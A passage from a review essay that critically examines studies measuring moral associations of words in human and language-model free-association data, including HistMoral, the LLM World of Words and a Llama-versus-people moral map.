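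The method did worst in Spanish. Ramezani and Xu suspect the translation was at fault, because they translated the English moral words with Google Translate, which does not distinguish the Rioplatense dialect from other Spanish. This is plausible, but the Spanish data also had only 70 people per cue instead of 100, which makes every score noisier. And even a perfect translation of an American list might miss words that have moral meaning in Buenos Aires.

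Ramezani and Xu also tested the method on each moral foundation separately. They calculated each foundation's score using only its words from MFD 2.0 and compared it with the eMFD. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the words.

| Foundation | Words compared | Moral Association Graph | Word2Vec | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1,895 | 0.291 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
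| Fairness | 1,514 | 0.232 | 0.193 | 0.20 |
| Loyalty | 1,714 | 0.212 | −0.121 | 0.11 |
| Authority | 1,737 | 0.301 | 0.192 | 0.12 |
| Sanctity | 1,893 | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.19 |

These correlations are small. Judging by their squares, one set of ranks accounts for roughly 4% to 9% of the variation in the other. All are statistically significant, but with more than 1,500 words even a very weak correlation would be. The associations' advantage over GPT-3.5 is clear for authority and loyalty and negligible for care. It disappeared when Ramezani and Xu pooled all five foundations in an earlier version of the paper, where the correlations were 0.199 for the associations and 0.20 for GPT-3.5.

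The eMFD may be part of the problem, since it gives neutral words moral scores for appearing in passages about moral matters. Even a perfect measure of people's moral associations would not fully agree with it. Still, Xiang and colleagues overstate the findings when they cite this work to say that English speakers' moral values "can be reliably recovered from their word associations".

### Whole texts and the pandemic

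Adding up the scores of individual words gives a moral score for a text. On about 7,000 Reddit posts, the average association score had a rank correlation of 0.475 with people's judgements of whether the post was about a moral matter. This is much higher than any of the eMFD results, perhaps because sorting moral posts from others is easier than ranking words within a foundation. Word2Vec did slightly better, at 0.522. The association scores had the highest correlations by a narrow margin on tweets (0.276) and on short statements about social rules (0.244).

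GPT-4 did worse, at 0.375, 0.209 and 0.187, but this is a poor test of it. As Ramezani and Xu describe the procedure, every method scored the words one at a time, so GPT-4 never processed a whole sentence.

They also looked for changes in words' moral associations during the pandemic. The project had collected Rioplatense Spanish responses to the same cues before March 2020 and again from December 2020. Of 107 words that had become important in the pandemic, such as "protocol", 43 (40%) gained moral associations, as did 64 (43%) of 150 unrelated words, such as "rain". The gains were larger among the pandemic words, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

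It is hard to tell whether this was a moral change. Earlier research on the same data had found that pandemic words moved closer to words about health and sanitation, and the moral list contains words such as "health" and "disease". People who began to answer "health" to "protocol" would have raised the moral score of "protocol" even if their opinions had not changed.

### HistMoral and the reconstruction of past associations

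Nobody in 1900 collected people's word associations for as many as 12,000 cues. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the first words that would have come to mind when people then saw a cue such as "cigarette". Their system, HistMoral, learns how recent text relates to recent associations and then applies that relationship to old text.

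The researchers began with moral scores from the English Small World of Words. Alongside moral relevance they calculated moral polarity. If *P* of a cue's *T* responses are morally positive and *N* are morally negative, its polarity is

polarity = (*P* − *N*) / 2*T* + 1/2

A score of 0.5 means that positive and negative responses balance. In the "cigarette" example, if all 24 moral responses count as negative, the polarity is (0 − 24)/200 + 0.5, or 0.38. Because the formula divides by all responses, a cue with few moral responses always scores close to 0.5, however negative those few are. Polarity in this form therefore partly measures relevance.

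They also corrected the dictionary, MFD 2.0, which lists "war" as a virtue word for loyalty. They used people's ratings of how pleasant words are to move unpleasant virtue words to the negative side and pleasant vice words to the positive side, and removed 13 words that people often use with no moral meaning, including "order", "clean" and "community".

For each period, HistMoral takes the average of the embeddings BERT produces for a word across all the sentences containing it, along with a network of the words that tend to appear next to it. A graph neural network, which updates each word's numbers using those of its neighbours, learns to predict the moral scores from this information. The researchers trained it on American English of the 2000s and then ran it on every decade back to the 1850s. They trained another version on *New York Times* text from 1987 to 2007.

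The researchers set aside a fifth of the words during training. For these words, predictions from the American English texts had a correlation of 0.669 with the human scores for relevance and 0.675 for polarity. Predictions from the newspapers had correlations of 0.645 and 0.665. These correlations are respectable, but they leave more than half of the variation unexplained. They also apply only to the recent period. There are no word associations from the 1850s to check that decade's scores against, and the relation between text and association may have been different then.

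Ramezani and colleagues check their results for the past against cases where they know roughly what to expect. Diseases had higher moral relevance than random words, and political leaders had higher moral relevance than ordinary first names. "Axis" rose sharply in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, when George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". But the dictionary would produce some of these results by itself. "Disease" is a sanctity word and "president" an authority word, and neither is among the 13 words the researchers removed. A system trained on these scores will give "cholera" and "Roosevelt" high moral relevance whether or not anyone judges them morally. Changes over time, such as the rise of "Axis", are better evidence because a fixed word list cannot explain them so easily.

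### Moral polarity and valence

HistMoral's polarity scores might measure only valence, meaning how pleasant a word is. "Dessert" is pleasant but has little to do with morality, whereas many people may see "smoking" as both unpleasant and immoral, which makes valence and morality hard to separate. The researchers estimated each word's valence from the emotional tone of the sentences it appeared in. Across 20,788 words, these estimates had a correlation of 0.445 with moral polarity. The researchers conclude that valence and moral polarity overlap but are not the same.

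The true overlap could be considerably higher than this figure, because a sentence's tone is a crude guide to the valence of any single word in it, and measurement errors lower correlations. The researchers had also used pleasantness ratings to decide which moral words were positive, so their method itself created some overlap.

Two further checks suggest that polarity carries some information beyond valence. Diseases had higher moral relevance and more negative polarity than other words of similar valence. Differences in polarity also helped significantly in telling the winners of historical conflicts from the losers, while differences in valence did not. The prediction was right just 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the extra information was slight. A more direct test would compare polarity scores from people's own responses with people's own ratings of pleasantness. The researchers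 had both sets of data for thousands of words.

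## Collecting free associations from language models

### One model in place of many people

In the human data, 100 sets of answers to a cue come from 100 people. With a language model, researchers usually run the same prompt 100 times and treat each run as a participant. The answers vary only because the software draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Extra runs therefore estimate those probabilities more precisely, but they do not add the differences in upbringing or religion found among human participants.

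The models' answers also vary less than people's. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared people's first responses to 490 English cues with those of three small or medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, and 47% of them said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17 different answers, Llama gave 4, and Qwen gave "sand" all 100 times.

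Raising the temperature produces more variety, but the answers become less typical of people. Rodriguez and colleagues measure the typicality of a response *r* to a cue *c* as

typicality(*c*, *r*) = (strength(*c* → *r*) − *m<sub>c</sub>*) / *s<sub>c</sub>*

where *m<sub>c</sub>* and *s<sub>c</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths of all the distinct responses people gave to that cue. A response that no person gave has a strength of zero. The table shows averages over all responses.

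| Respondent | Temperature | Distinct first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No model matched people on both measures at any temperature. Xiang and colleagues raised Llama's temperature to bring the variety of its responses closer to people's, but this probably also made the responses less typical.

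Rodriguez and colleagues liken Qwen to a single prototypical person who always gives the most common answer, and suggest that this may be because Qwen is larger than the other models. But each of the three models comes from a different developer, so differences in training could explain the result equally well. Instruction tuning may also make the answers less varied, because it teaches a model to give one good reply. The team tested only instruction-tuned models, so it cannot tell from its data whether instruction tuning has this effect.

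Another approach is to give the model a different persona in each run. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, ran GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more than a million times each. Every prompt gave the age, gender, education, dialect and location of a real participant. The responses were still less diverse than people's, and they did not fully reproduce the differences between demographic groups. (The team left Llama at its default temperature of 0.6, which would have narrowed its answers anyway.)

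### Sampled answers and word probabilities

With an open model, researchers can also read the probability of a response directly. If a word *w* consists of the tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, its probability after the cue *c* is

*P*(*w*|*c*) = Π<sub>k</sub> *P*(*t<sub>k</sub>* | *c*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>k−1</sub>)

Suppose a model splits "sinful" into "sin", with a probability of 0.02, and "ful", with a probability of 0.3 after "sin". The probability of "sinful" is then 0.006. To get the probability of "sin" as a complete answer, the researcher has to multiply 0.02 by the probability that the answer ends after "sin".

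Reading probabilities directly from the model helps most with rare answers, since a response with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. But the researcher has to choose the candidate words beforehand, while sampling can produce answers nobody expected. Second and third responses are also harder to handle this way, because their probabilities depend on the earlier ones. Rodriguez and colleagues call repeated prompting a proxy for the model's probabilities. It works for words of several tokens and on closed models whose probabilities outsiders cannot see.

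Sampled associations are a rather poor guide to a model's activations. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, gave 5,000 common nouns to eight open models and collected about 630 associations per noun from each. They used these to estimate how similar each pair of nouns was, and compared the estimates with the similarity of the same model's activations. The average correlation was only 0.18. It rose to 0.43 when the model instead had to pick the two words most related to each noun from a list of 16. Activation similarities averaged over the other seven models predicted the model's own better than either task, with a correlation of 0.74.

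Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weak result to sparse data. Two nouns with related meanings may share few responses, whereas the forced choice covers every pair of nouns. The forced choice is also a direct question about relatedness, which may have given it a further advantage. The gap between the two tasks was widest for abstract nouns, such as those for thoughts, attributes and feelings.

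### The LLM World of Words

*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* presents a public set of model responses for comparison with the human norms. The researchers gave the 12,282 cues from the English Small World of Words to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a low-cost Anthropic model from 2024. The prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue and gave "water, beach, sun" as example responses to "sea", which may have steered the models towards simple nouns. Each model answered every cue 100 times, producing more than three million responses.

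To clean the responses, the developers corrected spelling, changed British forms to American and plural nouns to singular, and removed articles. They also deleted responses that repeated the cue or another answer in the same set. They did the same to the human data, which left 11,545 cues. Some nonsense responses remained, such as Mistral's frequent answers of "input", "output" or "association", which apparently echoed the prompt. The developers had no systematic way to remove these, since "input" is a sensible response to "feedback".

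The developers then built one association network for people and one for each model. If "cat" was a response to "dog" 20 times and "dog" was a response to "cat" 25 times, the two words got a single link with a weight of 25. They dropped words that are not in WordNet, a large database of English words, and then links with a weight of 1. Dropping these links removes typing errors and private jokes, but it also removes the link to "sin" if only one person in 100 gave that response.

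| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses before filtering | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Missing responses | 9.1% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Words in the final network | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 | 15,596 |
| Links in the final network | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| People's links that the model lacks | – | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| The model's links that people lack | – | 51% | 81% | 24% |

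The last two rows cover only words that are in both networks. Haiku's network is small, and about three quarters of its links are also in people's network, but it lacks most of the links people make. Llama's network is larger than people's, and most of its links are not in theirs. An overall overlap figure doesn't show this difference, because shared links make up a similar proportion of all links in both comparisons (15% for Haiku and 13% for Llama).

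Llama's variety here is surprising, because it gave few different answers at a temperature of 1 in Rodriguez and colleagues' test. The developers did not publish the temperature they used. Rodriguez and colleagues asked them for it without success, and concluded from their own trials that it was probably not 1. Until the temperature is known, the diversity figures are weak evidence of how varied each model's associations are.

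### One step of simulated priming

To check the networks, the developers simulated a priming experiment, in which people see one word (the prime) before they have to recognise another (the target). The simulation puts a quantity of "activation" on the prime and lets it spread along the links. At each step, every word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. With *a<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) for the activation of word *j* after *t* steps, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* for the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, the rule is

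*a<sub>j</sub>*(*t* + 1) = ½ *a<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) + ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) *w<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>ik</sub>*

Suppose "woman" has links to "mother" (50), "nurse" (30) and "doctor" (20), and starts with 100 units. After one step, "woman" keeps 50 units, and "mother" has 25, "nurse" 15 and "doctor" 10. If "man" has a link of 30 to "doctor" and its other links add up to 70, the same step from "man" gives "doctor" 15 units. Researchers use differences like this one, between 15 and 10, to measure gender stereotypes.

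In later steps, activation also spreads through indirect routes. Suppose "nurse" has only two links, to "woman" and "doctor", each with a weight of 30. If activation starts at "woman", then in the second step "doctor" keeps 5 units and receives 5 more from "woman" and 3.75 from "nurse", for a total of 13.75. In the real networks, the number of steps is twice the longest distance between any two words. The researchers then rescale the results, because words with many links receive activation regardless of the prime.

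The test used 50 targets, each with a related and an unrelated prime, such as "toenail" and "show" for "clipper". In all four networks, related primes activated the targets more than unrelated primes did. The effect sizes were 0.870 for people and between 0.859 and 0.869 for the models. If the developers divided the test statistic by the square root of the number of pairs, as is usual, 0.870 is the highest value that 50 pairs allow. The test was therefore too easy to reveal differences between the networks.

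Activation also correlated with people's reaction times (between −0.61 and −0.66), meaning that people recognised strongly activated targets faster. But the developers pooled related and unrelated pairs, so much of the correlation may again reflect the difference between the two. Haiku had the strongest correlation even though its network lacks 84% of people's links. The test shows that the networks contain semantic information, but not that they have the same fine structure as people's.

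### Bias about social groups

Three of the dataset's four developers used the same simulation in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. For gender, they activated five pairs of primes, such as "woman" and "man", and compared how much activation reached 25 stereotypically female and 25 stereotypically male adjectives. For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they tested whether people rate the words each group activated as positive or negative. For the two main American parties, they used lists of words that people link to eight emotions.

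| Topic | People's network | Models' networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | The strongest stereotypes of the four networks | Stereotypes in all three, weakest in Mistral |
| Religion | "Christian" and "buddhist" more positive, "muslim" more negative | "Muslim" more positive than in people's network, and above "christian" in Mistral and Llama |
| Ethnicity | "European" most positive, "african" most negative | "African" also negative, but "european" not the most positive |
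| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Differences in all three; in Llama, "gay" and "lesbian" more positive and "bisexual" more negative |
| Party | Anger, disgust, fear and sadness closer to "republican", trust closer to "democrat" | Trust closer to "republican" in all three; Llama the reverse of people on all eight emotions |

The gender result is the most solid because it held in all four networks, regardless of how the researchers rescaled the activation. Path lengths also help explain it. In people's network and in Haiku's, the paths from "feminine" to "compassionate" and from "masculine" to "forceful" were shorter than those between the mismatched pairs. Exceptions included Haiku's closer link from "courageous" to "female" than to "male".

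The party result is the weakest. For the other topics, the researchers rescaled each set of activations by the square root of its sum of squares. For parties, this method put all eight emotions closer to the same party within each network, so that joy and sadness went together. The researchers switched to rescaling by the sum because those results fitted a theory of emotions better. They say so openly, but the party result is poor evidence because they chose the method by whether its results looked right.

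Each word has only one node, so the network combines the meanings of ambiguous words. For example, one of the primes for sexual orientation was "straight", which also describes lines and roads. A network could also link "african" to unpleasant words because people think of poverty or disease, without anyone judging Africans to be bad, so low valence does not necessarily indicate moral disapproval.

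The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have overcorrected some human biases, which would explain the positive scores for "muslim" and "gay". This is plausible, but they did not test base models, which would show whether the reversal existed before instruction tuning.

### Associations, definitions and categories

A common theory in psychology distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) ask whether the knowledge behind the two is structured differently. They use free associations to represent System 1. For System 2, they build one network from dictionary definitions and a category network that links words to their synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms.

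Merging any two of the three networks lost information about their structure for people, but the association and category networks for Mistral and Llama could be merged with little loss. One reason is that the models often gave associations when the researchers had asked for category relations. For example, a model asked for the opposite of "chair" was likely to answer "table" instead of giving no answer.

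Gender stereotypes were also weaker in people's definition and category networks than in their associations on all four topics, which included professions and personality traits. The models showed no consistent pattern. Abramski and colleagues infer that structured knowledge helps regulate bias in people but not in these models.

That conclusion goes too far. The "human" definitions and categories come from WordNet, a reference work, while the associations come from volunteers. Careful editing could explain both the clear categories and the weaker stereotypes. A fairer comparison would ask ordinary people for definitions and opposites under the same conditions as the models. The study does give a good reason to check what a model was doing when it answered, since a model asked for an opposite may give an association instead.

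### Emotional words in Slovenian

Moral words tend to be emotional, so a small Slovenian study of emotional words is closer to the subject than most. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) chose 20 very positive and 20 very negative cues from the Slovenian Small World of Words, including the words for "truth", "freedom", "violence" and "betray". They asked Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovenian, what each word reminded them of.

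The models' overlap with people was 18% for Llama, 14% for GaMS and 23% for Claude. Vintar and Javoršek note that two groups of people rarely overlap by more than 40%, so these figures are better than they look. They are also rough, because they correspond to 22, 17 and 28 matches among 120 responses, and Claude had only six more matches than Llama.

| | People | Llama | Claude | GaMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
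| Average valence of responses to positive cues | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Average valence of responses to negative cues | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On this scale 0.5 is neutral. All three models answered negative cues with more negative words than people did. For positive cues the difference was smaller and did not appear in GaMS. Vintar and Javoršek think this may be because people often answer a word with its opposite, which pulls the average towards the middle, while the models almost never did. People also joked more often. One answered "death" with "why are bananas yellow", and another answered "truth" (*resnica*) with "no diaper" (*ni plenica*), apparently for the rhyme.

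### What to expect for moral words

Low variety in a model's responses will push moral relevance scores to extremes. In the earlier example, 24 of 100 people answered "cigarette" with a moral word, giving a score of 0.24. A model that answers "smoke" every time scores 0. Even with three responses per run, a model that always repeats the same three can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Minority moral views will disappear first, such as that of the few people who connect divorce with sin.

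Language models are likely to exaggerate moral polarity as well. Suppose that 60 of 100 human responses to "cruelty" are morally negative and 15 are opposites such as "kindness". The polarity formula that Ramezani and colleagues use gives a score of (15 − 60)/200 + 0.5, or 0.275. If a model gives negative words in place of the opposites, its score falls to 0.125, even though answering "kindness" doesn't imply a better opinion of cruelty. The Slovenian results suggest this effect, but 40 cues are too few to show how large it will be.

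Free associations were a poorer guide to a model's activations than forced choices, and the gap was largest for abstract words, a group that includes "justice" and "loyalty". An audit that aims to describe a model's internal organisation would therefore benefit from a forced-choice task. For contested subjects such as religion and sexuality, it is hard to predict even the direction in which a model's associations will differ from people's, because developers may have tuned the model's answers on these subjects. All of these expectations are based on models from 2023 to 2025. If later models concentrate their answers as strongly as Qwen did, running the same prompt 100 times will mostly produce the same answer.

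## A moral map of Llama compared with people's

Xiang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's moral associations with people's across a whole vocabulary. They collected the model's responses to about 12,000 cues, built one association network for people and one for Llama, and gave every word in both a moral score. They conclude that people and Llama largely agree about the most positive concepts and differ more about the most negative ones, where Llama's associations are more abstract and less emotional. The data support the claim about abstraction fairly well and the other claims less well.

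### Matching Llama's variety to people's

The instructions ask what words "mean to people like you and me", so Llama was answering in the role of a person.

Before the full run, the researchers tried a range of temperatures on 400 random cues. They compared the responses with the human data on variety, measured as the total number of distinct words, and on split-half reliability. As the temperature rose, the responses became more varied and less reliable, which brought both measures closer to the human values. The researchers chose 2.1 as the best setting.

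The match was incomplete. Both final networks contain 12,216 words, but people's has 963,043 links and Llama's has 502,174. The average word has 114 connections in people's network and 77 in Llama's. Llama's lower counts fit what Rodriguez and colleagues found for the same model at a temperature of 2.

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether people give the responses that Llama gave. They took 279 cues from MFD 2.0, with equal numbers of verbs, adjectives and nouns, and calculated what share of Llama's most frequent responses also appeared in the human data. The share was almost 100% for Llama's top response and just under 80% for its top ten. The test is generous because a response counts as a match even if only one person gave it.

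### Spreading moral scores through the network

The seed words were the 626 cues that are also in MFD 2.0. The researchers gave each seed word its dictionary value of 1, −1 or 0 for every foundation and started all other words at 0.

The scores then spread along the links. At each step, a word's new score is a mixture of its neighbours' current scores and its own starting value:

*F*<sub>t+1</sub> = α*SF*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − α)*F*<sub>0</sub>

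*F*<sub>t</sub> is a table with a row for each word and a column for each foundation, holding the scores after *t* steps, and *F*<sub>0</sub> holds the starting values. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of a score comes from the neighbours. *S* holds the adjusted link weights. If *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the link between words *i* and *j*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the total weight of all of word *i*'s links, then

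*S<sub>ij</sub>* = *W<sub>ij</sub>* / √(*d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*)

As in the Moral Association Graph, the division keeps words with many links from dominating.

Suppose a network has only three words in a chain, "mother", "birth" and "life", and each link has a weight of 1. "Mother" is a seed with a care score of 1, and α is 0.75. "Birth" has two links and the other words have one each, so both adjusted weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Multiplying by α gives 0.53, which is the share of a word's score that reaches each neighbour at each step.

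| Step | mother | birth | life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Final | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The scores swing back and forth before they settle. "Life" ends up with a care score of 0.16 although it has no direct link to "mother". The Moral Association Graph would not capture this connection because it uses only the responses to one cue at a time.

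The researchers chose α separately for each network, picking the value that agreed best with the eMFD words set aside for tuning. They used 0.75 for one network and 0.9 for the other. (The appendix assigns 0.75 to Llama and 0.9 to people, while the main text has it the other way round.) With α at 0.9, the chain above settles at 0.31 for "mother", 0.33 for "birth" and 0.21 for "life", so "birth" scores higher than the seed word it got its score from. Because α differed, the two maps would have differed even if people and Llama had given identical responses. Some of the reported differences may therefore come from this setting, and the researchers could check how many by running both networks with the same α.

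### Agreement with the crowdsourced dictionary

Xiang and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with the eMFD values of the remaining words. The overall rank correlation was 0.28 for people's network and 0.29 for Llama's. The two networks differed most on sanctity and authority. The researchers suggest that Llama's network sometimes agreed better with the eMFD because both are based on text, whereas people's associations also draw on their senses and experience.

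Correlations of this size account for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. We can also infer almost nothing from them about how well people and Llama agree with each other, because two sets of scores that correlate at 0.28 and 0.29 with a third can correlate with each other at anywhere from −0.84 to 1. Correlating people's scores directly with Llama's across all 12,000 words would be much more informative, but the researchers instead compared the words at the two ends of each ranking.

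Xiang and colleagues conclude that their method reflects people's moral views better than Ramezani and Xu's Moral Association Graph, whose pooled correlation with the eMFD was about 0.20. But Ramezani and Xu used the eMFD's probabilities as their target, not its values from −1 to 1. If Xiang and colleagues took their comparison figures from the earlier paper, the two methods were predicting different things, and the improvement might be due to the target rather than the larger network.

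The preprint also seems to contain a copying error. Its table swaps the correlations that Ramezani and Xu report for authority (0.301) and loyalty (0.212). If this is a mistake, it makes the new method look about 0.09 better than it should on authority, compared with the old method, and about 0.09 worse on loyalty. The comparison between people and Llama does not use these figures, so it is unaffected.

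### The most positive and most negative words

For the comparison, the researchers added up each word's five scores and rescaled the totals using the median absolute deviation. This usually means subtracting the median total from each word's total and dividing by the median distance from that median, so that half of all words fall between −1 and 1. The table shows the ten highest and ten lowest words in each ranking.

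| | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | church (62), religion (53), God (48), priest (37), holy (35), religious (34), catholic (33), kind (30), caring (26), worship (26) | church (52), kindness (41), religion (40), priest (36), prayer (34), bible (34), faith (34), family (33), compassion (32), holy (30) |
| Most negative | disgusting (−28), traitor (−27), vomit (−27), hurt (−26), dirty (−26), pain (−25), bad (−25), thief (−24), gross (−24), sick (−24) | betrayal (−43), prejudice (−38), cheating (−37), disgusting (−36), discrimination (−33), dishonest (−32), deception (−31), dishonesty (−30), racism (−30), infidelity (−28) |

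Four of the ten most positive words are the same in both rankings, and a fifth nearly matches ("kind" and "kindness"). Six of people's ten negative words belong mainly to sanctity, while nine of Llama's belong mainly to fairness. The only word on both negative lists is "disgusting", which Llama's network places under fairness.

Lists of ten words exaggerate the disagreement, however. The researchers also took the 50 most negative words for each foundation from each network and merged the two lists. Each merged list has 60 to 70 distinct words, so the original lists share 30 to 40 of their 50 words. Part of this overlap arises because both networks started from the same vice words. Even so, the difference between people and Llama is better described as a different ranking of the same vices than as a different set of vices.

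The different ranking may have more to do with synonyms than with condemnation. Suppose "prejudice" and "discrimination" are both seeds with a value of −1, and each is linked only to the other. With α at 0.75, both keep a score of −1. If "prejudice" is instead linked only to a neutral word such as "pride", its score shrinks to −0.57, because part of it now comes from a word that started at zero. Llama mostly answered "prejudice" with near-synonyms, and answered those words with one another, whereas people often said "pride" or "race". Someone who answers "race" may disapprove of prejudice just as much as someone who answers "bigotry", but the calculation gives the word a milder score.

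Xiang and colleagues found such a dense cluster around "prejudice" and "discrimination" in Llama's network, and they note that dense links help moral scores to spread. For the most negative loyalty and authority words, the total weight of the links was about twice as high in Llama's network as in people's, while for care and sanctity the totals were similar. This would push Llama's social vices ahead of its bodily ones even if Llama and people had the same moral outlook. The researchers prefer a deeper explanation, that people's associations come from personal and sensory experience while Llama's come from written discussion of social problems. Both explanations could be true, since Llama may have learned from written discussion to answer one abstract noun with another.

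Words with several meanings have a similar effect. People answered "kind" with "type" and "sort", and "gross" with "net" and "large". Llama gave none of these answers and responded only to the meanings related to character and disgust. In people's associations, the other meanings link these words to neutral parts of the vocabulary, which dilutes their moral scores.

The scores in the human list may also reflect unpleasantness as much as morality. "Vomit" is the third most negative word, ahead of "thief", yet people rarely blame someone for being sick. A dictionary that includes degradation among the vices of sanctity will tend to give disgusting things negative scores. Ramezani and colleagues checked their own moral scores against estimates of valence for this reason, but Xiang and colleagues did not.

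The agreement on positive words has a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues attribute it to the long and favourable place of religion in Western culture, which shaped both the participants and Llama's training text. But the dictionary counts piety as a virtue, so religious words will score well in any network where they are linked to one another. The most common human responses that Llama did not give included "pedophile" for "priest", and "war" and "fear" for "religion". Despite this, "priest" scored 37 for people and 36 for Llama, evidently because the many links to "church" and "holy" outweighed the link to child abuse. Treating the score as a measure of people's attitude to priests would therefore miss a striking difference between their responses and Llama's.

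### "Abortion" and other words with opposite signs

Some words had a positive score in one network and a negative score in the other. The paper gives twelve examples.

| Word | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| abortion | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| immigrant | −0.62 | 1.1 |
| politician | −6.6 | 6.5 |
| capitalist | −0.16 | 0.97 |
| homosexual | −0.55 | 1.03 |
| commercial | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| jail | 0.06 | −3.15 |
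| air | 1.09 | −0.73 |
| plastic | 0.19 | −1.25 |
| Soviet | 2.27 | −0.44 |
| bees | 0.23 | −0.82 |
| snob | 1.15 | −0.32 |

The scores for abortion, immigrants and homosexuality are much too small to show that people disapprove of them while Llama approves. "Church" reaches 62 on the same scale and half of all words lie between −1 and 1, so people's score of −0.45 for "abortion" is ordinary and Llama's 1.5 is only slightly unusual. If the researchers subtracted the median, zero marks the middle of the ranking rather than moral neutrality, and a small negative score means only that a word ranks a little below the middle.

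Adding up the five foundation scores can also leave a word with strong links to both virtues and vices near zero, just like a word with no moral links. The main foundations for "abortion" are care and authority. If people's responses connect it with both harm and law, the two could largely cancel out. "Abortion" and "plastic" can therefore have similar totals for different reasons, so it would be more useful to report the five scores separately for contested words.

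A positive score does not necessarily mean that people approve of what a word describes. For example, "snob" has a positive score among people, although few admire snobs. The word's main foundation is authority, so the positive score may come from responses about wealth or high rank that lead to words for leadership and respect. The same caution applies to "immigrant" and "homosexual".

"Politician" is the one clear case, scoring −6.6 for people and 6.5 for Llama. Its main foundation in people's network is fairness, which would fit responses such as "liar" and "corrupt". Llama may have answered with neutral or respectful words about public office. "Jail" is a weaker case because Llama's score of −3.15 is well outside the middle range, but people's score is very close to zero.

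The researchers report no margin of error for any of these scores. They could estimate one as they estimated the reliability of the associations, by splitting the participants in half, building a network from each half and comparing the moral scores. If the score for "abortion" often changed sign between two halves of the human sample, a change of sign between people and Llama would not be evidence that they differ.

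### Emotional and concrete responses

Xiang and colleagues describe Llama's associations with negative moral words as "more sterile", meaning less emotional and more abstract. They base this on responses to the merged lists of the most negative words. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | All negative words |
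|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Emotional" responses, people | 72% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| "Emotional" responses, Llama | 61%* | 54%* | 54%* | 59%* | 58%* | 55%* |
| Emotional intensity, people | 4.24 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Emotional intensity, Llama | 4.10 | 3.77 | 3.82 | 4.10* | 3.60* | 3.17* |
| Concrete responses, people | 35% | 24% | 24% | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| Concrete responses, Llama | 24%* | 12%* | 12%* | 16%* | 33%* | 36%* |
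| Concreteness score, people | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Concreteness score, Llama | 2.7* | 2.2* | 2.3* | 2.5* | 3.0* | 2.9* |

For the first two rows, the researchers counted a response as emotional if it appeared anywhere in a list of more than 13,000 English words that volunteers had rated for arousal, meaning how calm or excited a word makes them feel. The low end of that scale is for words that leave people relaxed, bored or sleepy, so even a word that everyone finds boring counts as emotional. The percentages therefore show that more of people's responses were on the list, but they don't measure emotion.

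That could happen for mundane reasons. The list contains the basic forms of words, but Llama's responses included plurals such as "stereotypes", "biases" and "prejudices". Unless the researchers converted these to the singular, they would not have found them on the list. A high temperature also produces more unusual words, which a list of common vocabulary is less likely to include.

The intensity rows are a better measure because they use the arousal ratings themselves. People's responses were significantly more intense for sanctity and for the negative words as a whole. Llama's were significantly more intense for authority, by 0.32 points, the largest gap in either direction. Care, fairness and loyalty showed no significant difference. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's responses could be more intense for the abstract foundations, but their general description of Llama as less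 emotional does not reflect this.

The Slovenian study of emotional words also counts against calling models' associations sterile. Vintar and Javoršek looked up responses in a dictionary that labels words as negative or not. For the negative cues, 47% of people's responses were labeled negative, compared with 58% for each of the three models. The study was small and measured valence rather than arousal, so it doesn't directly contradict the arousal figures. A response such as "sadness" can be very negative without being exciting. But the result suggests that "less emotional" is the wrong summary of how models respond to unpleasant words.

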